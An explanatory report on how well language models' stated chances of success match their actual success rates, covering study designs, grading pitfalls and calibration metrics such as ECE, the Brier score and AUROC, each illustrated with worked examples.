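# Testing whether language models overestimate their own chance of success: calibration of self-reports and its stability across model sizes

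## What it means for a model's self-report to be calibrated

A language model's self-report, in this context, is its reply when asked how likely it is to succeed at a task. The model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it succeeds. For example, a calibrated model succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it assigns a 70% chance. Researchers test for this by collecting a model's predictions, having it attempt the tasks, and comparing the predictions with the results.

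A model's stated chance of success can be far from its actual success rate. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested two models on token-auth-websocket, one of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which models work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Before either model started, each put its chance of completing the task at 88%, so the predictions alone gave a user no reason to prefer one to the other. One was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, and the other was GLM-5.2, which is about eighty times larger. Each then made 32 separate attempts. GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times (81%), about what one would expect if its true chance were 88%. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, which would practically never happen if its true chance were 88%.

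### What a model reports, and when

A self-report is anything a model outputs about its own performance when asked. It may be a rating, as in *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), where models rated from 1 to 10 how much effort a task took and how able they were to solve it. It may also be a stated success probability, the model's estimate of how likely it is to get a task right, which much of the literature calls "verbalized confidence". Calibration in the strict sense applies only to probabilities, because an effort rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate until someone converts it into one.

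A model can report its chance of success in advance, as with both of the 88% figures, or after it has produced an answer. In-advance reports help people decide whether to start a task at all, while after-the-fact reports help them decide whether to accept the result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, observe that most research has looked at after-the-fact reports, although in-advance ones matter most where a failed attempt has serious consequences. In two earlier studies they cite, many models were more overconfident after the fact than in advance, so one kind of report can't substitute for the other.

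A model overestimates its success when its average stated probability is higher than its success rate. The signed gap is the average stated probability minus the success rate, so a negative gap means underestimation. On token-auth-websocket, the gap was 88 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and about 7 for GLM-5.2.

A model is calibrated when its success rate matches its stated probability at each level of stated probability, not just on average. Suppose a model states 90% on hard tasks, of which it solves half, and 50% on an equal number of easy tasks, of which it solves 90%. The gap between its average stated probability and its overall success rate is zero, but every report is off by 40 points. Calibration is a property of a whole set of reports, so one failure after a prediction of 88% doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since 12% of such predictions should fail. Testing calibration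 takes many tasks, or many attempts at one task.

### Calibrated but uninformative, informative but too optimistic

Two hypothetical models attempt the same 100 tasks, and each solves 60. Model A states a 60% chance of success every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because it solved 60% of the tasks it rated at 60%, but its reports don't help a user choose which tasks to give it or which answers to check. Model B states 99% on each of the 60 tasks it solves and 95% on each of the 40 it fails. Its mean prediction is 97.4%, which is 37.4 points too high, but a user who notices the pattern can tell all of its successes from its failures.

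Discrimination is the degree to which a model's reports are higher for tasks it gets right than for tasks it gets wrong, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A has no discrimination, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, while B's is 1.

B's fault is easier to fix than A's. Recalibration uses tasks with known results to correct a model's reports. For B, it replaces 99% with 100% and 95% with 0%, which makes the reports calibrated as well as informative. It cannot make A's reports informative, because A gives the same number for every task.

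Two papers warn that a model's stated confidence can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out in a footnote that a system which guesses at random between two options and always states 50% gets a perfect score on the most common measure of calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a participant who states 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The paper uses the psychological term for discrimination, metacognitive sensitivity. According to the paper, poor calibration leads users to misinterpret the stated confidence, while confidence with no sensitivity at all gives them no information about whether an answer is right.

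On a second terminal task, mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B stated an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. It had stated a higher chance on the first task, which it never solved. GLM-5.2 stated 96% on mlflow-register and solved it 29 times, so its estimates ranked the two tasks correctly. Suvarna and colleagues picked these tasks as illustrations, and two tasks are too few to establish how well either model discriminates in general.

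### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

The word "overconfidence" covers several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the psychological research on people into three. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher than one does, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. In the classic test, people give a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Their ranges are too narrow and contain it less than half the time.

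A finding about one of these errors is poor evidence about another, because they can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse.

This report is about overestimation. Qwen3.5-9B was not asked about placement, such as whether it was as good as GLM-5.2. A few researchers have asked language models such questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) told a model to answer as a randomly chosen person, as an expert or as a layman, and compared its overconfidence in each role with its overconfidence as itself. This is a rather indirect test of placement, because the "others" are the same model playing a part.

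Overprecision, or being too sure that a belief is correct, is harder to exclude from a measure of overestimation. Moore and Healy warn that the most popular design in the field, which asks how likely a particular answer is to be right, combines the two errors. Someone who picks "a precious stone" as the meaning of "absinthe" and states 90% confidence has overestimated their chance of being right and is also too sure of a belief, and no further analysis can separate the two. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own tests of eleven models. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and the nine-point gap could be described as either error. One way to separate the errors is to ask for an expected total score on a whole test and the certainty of that estimate. A student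 who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed is too certain of her estimate, even though she underestimated her score. The ambiguity does little harm to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, since they need to know its chance of success whichever error is involved.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Researchers can also get a confidence figure from a language model without asking it for one. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If it assigns 0.9 to the letter B on a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take 0.9 as its confidence in B.

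Researchers often cannot see these numbers, though, because many commercial models return only text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude series as an example. Michael and colleagues planned to compare token probabilities with stated ones but could do so for only three of their eleven models. Comparing models from many companies requires a measure that works for all of them, which means one based on text.

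Token probabilities also depend on wording. In models like GPT-3, they represent uncertainty over the ways of expressing a claim, not over the claim itself, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. When there are twenty good ways to phrase an answer, each phrasing may get a low probability even though nearly all the probability falls on the same claim. A false claim can also get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the last. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposes sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and adding up the probabilities within each group. This works for short answers, but Lin and colleagues note that a complex claim has too many possible paraphrases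 to gather.

Written reasoning causes a further problem because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token C becomes very likely to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem and moved their token analysis to an appendix. The method hardly applies to a task like token-auth-websocket, because success depends on a long series of commands and the computer's responses, and no single string of tokens stands for "the task succeeded".

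Stated probabilities have their own weakness because the model generates them as text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, cautions that they may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or the model's training to follow instructions. They are also coarse. On one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the stated probabilities from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

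### From 2022 to 2024

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its actual success rate on that type of question. The calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the model's stated probabilities had a clearly smaller squared error than its token probabilities (22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms). On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities had a larger error than the token probabilities (15.5 against 10.4) and did no better than giving the same number for every question.

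Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published a broader study of Anthropic's models, mostly with token probabilities. It gave the field three results that later work keeps returning to:

- On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities of the letters were well calibrated in large models, and calibration improved with size across four models from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.
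- A model could judge its own answers. The researchers showed it an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "true". The result separated right answers from wrong ones, more sharply in larger models. Putting worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for discrimination.
- With extra training, a model could predict before answering whether it would get a question right. The predictions were well calibrated on the trivia questions used in training and often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

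The team also tried having the model write out a percentage for that last experiment, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early runs.

The size result covers only the probabilities of option letters, in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback, though people sometimes cite it as if it applied to self-reports in general. For stated probabilities, *ConfidenceBench* found in 2026 that larger scale generally helps but that newer models are not always better calibrated. The most accurate model it tested was not the best calibrated. Barkan and colleagues asked models for reports before they attempted coding tasks, and found that newer and larger models generally discriminated no better, with Claude models as the exception.

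Training on human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies steer the model, made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), possibly because the scoring models used in such training give higher scores to confident replies. To address this, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama model to state probabilities in words, with no special training. They compared these with how often each model gave the same answer in ten tries, a stand-in for the token probabilities that most of the companies withheld. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the average distance between confidence and success rate was 0.024 with stated probabilities, compared with 0.078 with repeated answers. Asking for several candidate answers, each with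 its own probability, often improved calibration further, but asking the model to reason step by step first did not.

By contrast, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that token probabilities were better calibrated on average than stated probabilities, in tests of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. It also found that which measure is better calibrated can depend on the text that comes before the answer when the researcher reads its token probability, which many studies don't report. Changing only that text, while keeping each answer and its stated probability fixed, reversed the result in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Stated probabilities have therefore not been proven more accurate, and the case for asking in words is that the method can be used more widely and that the number refers to the claim.

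Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of prompts on five models, including GPT-4, and scored calibration and discrimination separately. With a plain prompt, the models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, but their accuracy at each level was much lower. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones remained difficult, and no method was consistently best. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of frontier models from six laboratories, found the same tendency to answer near the top of the scale. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol placed almost all of its answers in that range, while Anthropic's Fable 5 showed more separation between its confidence levels.

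## How predictions and results are collected

Comparing a model's predictions with its results takes several steps, from choosing tasks to grading answers. Any step that raises the stated probabilities or lowers the measured success rate makes the model look more optimistic, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The choice of tasks

Most studies use questions with a single right answer or programming tasks checked by a set of tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues covered 38 kinds of task but list open-ended writing and dialogue as a gap, because these can't be graded simply as right or wrong.

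The mix of easy and hard tasks strongly affects the average gap between predicted and actual scores. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions in sets of ten and estimated how many it had got right in each set. Its estimates were about 5 percentage points too high on high-school biology and 30 points too high on expert-level physics. A test with more physics and less biology would have made the same model look more overconfident.

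In one experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts to solve Python problems. They drew equally from 271 problems that every model tested at the time had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so each model's expected success rate was 50%. This makes the models easy to compare, but it leaves out problems that only some of the models had solved.

### Predictions before the attempt

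For their simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model a problem, told it not to solve it and asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. Separately, they had the model write the program. Suvarna and colleagues gave the model only the description of a terminal task, with no access to the terminal, and asked for its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. They asked five times per task and took the mean, so the two predictions of 88% for token-auth-websocket are averages.

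Reasoning models make it harder to collect a prediction before the model attempts the task. They write out a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply. An instruction to reply only with a percentage doesn't restrict this reasoning, so the model may write and check the whole program before it states its chance of success. The researcher would then record an after-the-fact report as one made in advance.

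To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may spend on hidden reasoning, to zero for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models then made their predictions before working on the problems, but the test was less realistic. People usually let a reasoning model reason about a hard programming problem, which may change both its success rate and its predicted chance of success. The gap between the two could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured without reasoning. The researchers call this a significant limitation.

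The other solution is to use tasks that a model can't complete by reasoning alone. In a further experiment, Barkan and colleagues left reasoning on for some models and gave them 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where a model must fix a reported problem in an existing body of code. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting the solution. Because the first estimate came after one tool call, it was not strictly in advance. The terminal tasks of Suvarna and colleagues avoid that problem because the model predicts before it acts. It may still plan in hidden reasoning, but it can't test the plan before predicting.

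The wording of the request may also affect the estimates. For the single-step problems, Barkan and colleagues warned the model that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". On the longer tasks, they told it that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. They wanted careful estimates without explicitly telling the model to avoid overconfidence. Suvarna and colleagues just asked for a probability. If the warnings lowered the estimates, Barkan and colleagues measured less overestimation than a user would see after asking a plain question. The two teams used different tasks and mostly different models, so comparing the overestimation they found can't isolate the effect of the wording.

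### Asking for confidence apart from the answer

After-the-fact reports often come in the same reply as the answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for the answer followed by seven ratings. They put confidence last so that it would not influence the other ratings, though those could still influence confidence.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested the effect of asking for the prediction and the answers in separate prompts. In its method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the first prompt shows the model ten questions and asks only how many it can answer correctly. The second asks for the answers. The fairest comparison is with the one-reply version described above, because it also uses sets of ten questions and asks for a count. The table gives GPT-4o's results for six of the nine subject areas, as percentages.

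| Questions | One reply: expected / correct | Separate prompts: expected / correct |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 99.7 / 94.8 | 99.4 / 94.5 |
| High-school physics | 86.7 / 74.0 | 88.0 / 73.3 |
| College chemistry | 82.0 / 58.0 | 78.0 / 57.0 |
| Expert biology | 80.0 / 58.6 | 72.9 / 65.7 |
| Expert chemistry | 69.4 / 38.9 | 51.1 / 37.8 |
| Expert physics | 70.6 / 40.6 | 57.8 / 41.1 |

Separation roughly halved the gap on expert chemistry and physics but made little difference on most of the easier questions. The average gap across all nine areas fell from about 17 points to 12.

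The number of questions in a prompt mattered about as much as using separate prompts. The paper reports no substantial difference between sets of five and sets of ten, but in its figures the average gap is around 5 points larger for the smaller sets under both methods. With sets of five, the gap fell from about 23 points in one reply to 16 with separate prompts.

The method can also make a model underestimate its chance of success. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o answered 36% correctly, but its average predicted chance of success was 25%, compared with 78% in the one-reply version. The size of this underestimate is uncertain because the paper gives a calibration error of 6 points for the same run. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, which is 11 points, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

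A user can't tell from a count out of ten which answers to check. The method also changes two things at once, since the model gives its estimate in a separate prompt and without having produced any answers. The researchers suspect that producing answers interferes with judging them, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. The hidden-reasoning problem would return with a current reasoning model, because the model could answer all ten questions before giving its count.

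### Percentages, ratings and words

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, varied the numerical scale while keeping the questions and wording fixed. They tested six main models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. A model that gives 100 by default will overestimate its accuracy on any test where it makes mistakes.

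A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results for all six models. The calibration error, here the average distance between stated confidence and success rate, fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang recommend this scale as an alternative, but much of the improvement may come from how the error is calculated. For the main results, the researchers sorted the reports into ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). When nearly all reports fall on a few numbers, most of these groups are almost empty. The researchers also calculated the error for two models on the general-knowledge questions using groups with equal numbers of reports. For GPT-5.2, it was then 0.051 on the longer scale and 0.048 on the 0-to-20 scale, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 0.078 and 0.075.

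Raising the bottom of the scale did more harm. Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant no confidence at all and 100 meant certainty. The models kept their reports near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and discrimination fell for all six. Such a scale can also hide overestimation, because a model that reports 95 regardless of the scale would look less overconfident on it. A report of 95 means 95% on the usual scale but 87.5% on a scale from 60 to 100, where it is 35 steps up out of 40.

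Bhattacharyya and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 10 and checked in two ways whether the format affected them. First, they replaced the numbers with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent", and converted the replies back to numbers. Second, they asked for each rating separately instead of all seven together. Both checks covered four of their twelve models and a small selection of the easier tasks.

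They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, in a version called ICC(2,1). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between formats + remaining variance)

The variance between formats reflects a consistent shift, such as higher ratings in words than in numbers. The remaining variance reflects disagreements that change from item to item. Suppose a model rates three answers 4, 6 and 8 in numbers, and in words equivalent to 6, 8 and 10. The ordinary correlation is 1 because every rating in words is exactly two points higher. The intraclass correlation is lower because it counts that shift as disagreement. The variance between items is 4, the variance between formats is 2 and the remaining variance is 0, so the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 2 + 0), or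 about 0.67.

Agreement between ratings given as numbers and ratings given as phrases ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence and from 0.78 to 0.89 for effort, depending on the model. When the researchers asked for each rating alone, agreement with the original confidence and effort ratings was above 0.9 in all four models. Agreement was weaker for some other ratings. For self-esteem, which has no obvious meaning for a language model, agreement between numbers and phrases was only 0.55 to 0.61.

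The confidence and effort ratings are therefore not random noise, and asking for seven at once doesn't seem to distort them much. But ratings can agree closely and still be inaccurate, since a model that overrates itself equally in both formats would get a perfect agreement score of 1. The checks also left out the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, so they don't show whether ratings from the smallest models in a size comparison are as consistent.

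### One attempt or many

Suvarna and colleagues estimated each task's success rate from 32 attempts, each in a fresh copy of the environment, because a single attempt can only succeed or fail.

Even 32 attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts at token-auth-websocket, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 91% for its true success rate (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The model's prediction of 88% is inside that interval, so the 7-point gap could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-9B made the same prediction and never succeeded. Its interval is 0 to about 11%, so its prediction was at least 77 points too high. The uncertainty is greatest for a model that succeeds half the time, at about 16 points either way with 32 attempts. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many attempts.

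One attempt per task can be enough to estimate the average success rate over a whole benchmark. BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems, and with one attempt at each, chance shifts the overall success rate by no more than about 3 percentage points either way. Repeated attempts are most useful for questions about individual tasks, such as whether a model can never solve a task or solves it occasionally.

The success rate also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 43% of 100 terminal tasks with one harness and 25% with another. Their request for a prediction didn't mention the harness, so the model couldn't allow for it. With the second harness, the same predictions would have been 18 points further from the results.

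### Grading

If a grader wrongly marks right answers as failures, the model appears to overestimate itself. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of success on average and succeeds 70% of the time. If the grader rejects one right answer in ten, the measured success rate falls to 63%, and the model seems to overestimate by 7 points. The error is larger for more accurate models because they give more right answers that can be rejected. The same grader would lower the measured success rate by 9 points for a model that is right 90% of the time but by only 2 points for one that is right 20% of the time, which could distort a comparison between large and small models.

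Strict string matching can mark correct answers wrong. For example, "0.5" fails if the answer key has "1/2". Bhattacharyya and colleagues used this method for 500 free-response mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They acknowledge that it may be stricter than the benchmark's usual grading and note that they applied it to every model. Models that format answers differently could still lose different numbers of points.

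The answer key may contain errors. For biology and chemistry, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a corrected subset of Humanity's Last Exam, because audits had found that the answers to about 30% of the original questions contradicted published research. They took the physics questions from the original set. If 30% of a key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and stated 100% confidence would seem to overestimate its success rate by 30 percentage points.

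Where exact matching is impractical, researchers may use another model to judge the answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B for this on three sets of questions. On one set, which was multilingual, they checked ten of its judgments by hand. Ten is too few to rule out a high error rate, because a judge that got all ten right could still be wrong up to about 25% of the time.

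When a task allows partial scores, the pass mark affects the gap between predicted and actual success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set the threshold for success at half the tests passed on the harder programming problems, while Barkan and colleagues required a program to pass every test in their contract experiment. The lower threshold counts some broken programs as successes, which makes overestimation look smaller. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied the same threshold of one half to text simplification, using BLEU, a measure of how closely a text's wording matches a reference. This can fail a good simplification that uses different words.

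Researchers also have to decide what to do with incomplete cases. Suvarna and colleagues counted attempts that ended in an error as failures, which widens the gap between predicted and measured success even if the software caused the error. Dai and Wang excluded replies that did not follow the required format. If a model breaks the format more often on questions it gets wrong, excluding those replies raises its measured success rate and hides some of its overestimation.

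## How overestimation is measured

Researchers can use several statistics to compare a model's stated probability of success on each task with its graded result, and each statistic measures something different. An invented example can illustrate all of them. A model attempts 100 tasks. It states a 90% chance of success on 60 of them and solves 36, and it states a 50% chance on the other 40 and solves 12.

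In the formulas below, p is the stated probability for a task, y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and s is the success rate over all tasks. Some statistics use groups of tasks with the same or similar stated probabilities. For those, w is the group's share of all tasks, p is its average stated probability, q is its success rate, and Σ is the sum over the groups.

| Group | Share of tasks (w) | Stated probability (p) | Success rate (q) |
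|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 36 solved | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 40 tasks, 12 solved | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

### The signed gap

signed gap = average of (p − y) = average stated probability − success rate

The average stated probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the success rate is 0.48. The signed gap is therefore 0.26, which means the stated probabilities overestimate the number of successes by 26 per 100 tasks.

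The most direct measure of overestimation is the gap between a model's average stated chance of success and its actual success rate. It doesn't require grouping predictions by confidence, and it isn't biased in small samples. But overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others, and the gap doesn't show which tasks the model is likely to solve.

### The reliability curve and ECE

A reliability curve plots the success rate against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overestimation. The example has two points, at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), both below the diagonal.

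Meteorologists were making such comparisons by 1950, when Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts against the weather that followed. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time. He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster uses each part of the scale. A reliability curve should therefore show the number of tasks behind each point. Readers also need these counts to judge how far to trust each point. With 60 tasks, the success rate of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.72, while the same rate from five tasks would have an interval covering most of the scale.

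Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ w × |p − q|

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. This equals the signed gap because the model overestimates in both groups. If the errors went in opposite directions, ECE would be larger than the gap. ECE has no sign, so a model that underestimated its success by 26 points in every group would also score 0.26. For this reason, Michael and colleagues reported both the signed gap and ECE.

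Some researchers square the distances, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large errors. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses this version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. In the example it gives 0.265, close to the ordinary ECE. But if a model is 50 percentage points off on a tenth of its tasks and perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ordinary ECE is 0.05 and the squared version is 0.16. ECE figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

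### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The squared error is 0.01 for each of the model's 36 successes at 90% and 0.81 for each of its 24 failures at 90%. It is 0.25 for each of the 40 tasks at 50%, whatever the outcome. The average over all 100 tasks, 0.298, is the model's Brier score. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of the version used today.

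Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by stating something other than what they believed. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. On a task with a true chance of 60%, stating 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score.

The same equation leads to a split of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Averaging the right-hand side over the groups gives Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w × q(1 − q), which is 0.070 + 0.228 in the example. The second sum equals s(1 − s) − Σ w(q − s)², so

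Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ w(p − q)² = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.070
- resolution = Σ w(q − s)² = 0.6 × 0.0144 + 0.4 × 0.0324 = 0.0216
- uncertainty = s(1 − s) = 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496

Together they give 0.070 − 0.0216 + 0.2496 = 0.298.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses these parts more simply, as differences between Brier scores. Recalibration would replace each stated probability with the success rate of its group, so 90% would become 60% and 50% would become 30%. This would lower the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.228. Calibration error is the size of that improvement, 0.298 − 0.228. Uncertainty is the score of a constant report of the overall success rate, 0.2496. Resolution is how much the recalibrated reports improve on that constant report, 0.2496 − 0.228.

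Murphy's calibration error doesn't show how much of the problem is a general tendency to aim too high. A split that Yates published in 1982 does. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) recommends it as easier to understand:

Brier score = uncertainty + variance of p − 2 × covariance of p and y + (signed gap)²

For the example, this is 0.2496 + 0.0384 − 0.0576 + 0.0676. The last term, the square of the 26-point gap, accounts for nearly all of the calibration error of 0.070. Subtracting 26 points from every report would remove almost all of the miscalibration, without a separate correction for each group.

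The Brier score is hard to compare between models with different success rates because its uncertainty term depends on the success rate. A model that always reports its true success rate scores 0.25 if it succeeds half the time and 0.0475 if it succeeds 95% of the time. On 100 terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and about 0.30 for Tmax-9B, a small model. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Tmax-9B in 55%. If each had always reported its own success rate, they would have scored 0.20 and 0.25, a difference roughly half as large as the one observed.

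The Brier skill score, 1 − Brier score / uncertainty, adjusts for this by comparing each model's reports with a constant report of that model's actual success rate. It is positive if the model's reports are more accurate than the constant report and negative if they are less accurate. In the 100-task example it is −0.19.

### AUROC

AUROC = chance that a random success has a higher p than a random failure + ½ × chance of a tie

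The example has 48 successes and 52 failures, which give 48 × 52 = 2,496 pairs of one success and one failure. In 36 × 28 = 1,008 pairs, the model stated 90% for the success and 50% for the failure. In 12 × 24 = 288 pairs, it stated 50% for the success and 90% for the failure. The remaining 1,200 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is (1,008 + 600) / 2,496, or about 0.644.

How ties are counted matters for language models because they use so few different numbers. Nearly half the pairs in the example are ties. The result would be 0.40 if a program counted them all as wrong and 0.88 if it counted them all as right.

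AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it would still be 0.644 if the model had stated 51% instead of 90%. It therefore also works on ratings that aren't probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated it directly from ratings of 1 to 10, after reversing the effort scale so that a higher number always meant a better chance of success.

### Comparison with a constant report

Suppose another model has the same results on the 100 tasks but states a 48% chance of success every time. The table compares its reports with the original and recalibrated ones.

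| Statistic | Original: 0.9 and 0.5 | Constant: 0.48 | Recalibrated: 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0216 | 0 | 0.0216 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2496 | 0.2496 | 0.2496 |
| Brier score | 0.298 | 0.2496 | 0.228 |
| AUROC | 0.644 | 0.5 | 0.644 |

The constant report has a better signed gap, ECE and Brier score than the original reports, but it can't help a user choose between tasks. With the original reports, a user could assign the model only the 60 tasks it rated at 90%, and it would solve 60% of them instead of 48%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the condition for forecasts to have a better Brier score than the constant: their resolution must be larger than their calibration error. The original reports have a resolution of 0.0216 and a calibration error of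 0.070, so their overestimation worsens the Brier score more than their discrimination improves it.

Real data can produce the same effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had models rate how pleasant each task was, and those ratings had a lower calibration error than the models' confidence only because they stayed close to the average. A single statistic is therefore not enough to judge a set of reports.

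### Errors that cancel between easy and hard tasks

Suppose a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Its stated probability of success is 80% on each easy task, and it solves 48 of them (96%). Its stated probability is 60% on each hard task, and it solves 22 (44%). Across all 100 tasks, its average stated probability and its success rate are both 70%, so the signed gap is zero. But the gap is −16 points on the easy tasks and +16 on the hard ones.

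ECE is 0.16 here, so it does detect the errors, but it can also miss them. If the model states 70% on all 100 tasks and gets the same results, both the signed gap and ECE are zero, although the model overestimates by 26 points on the hard tasks and underestimates by 26 on the easy ones. ECE groups tasks by stated probability, so the hard and easy tasks fall into the same group and their errors cancel.

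Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same effect when models guessed a person's age at death. The models overestimated their chance of being right by about 25 percentage points when the guess had to be within one year, and underestimated their chance by about 11 points when it had to be within twenty. Because the overall gap depends on the mix of tasks, researchers should report the gap at each level of difficulty.

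Pooling easy and hard tasks can also inflate a model's measured discrimination. When the model states 80% on every easy task and 60% on every hard one, its AUROC over all 100 tasks is 0.81. Within each half it is 0.5, because the model gives every task there the same number and so can't indicate which ones it will solve. The 0.81 reflects only its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

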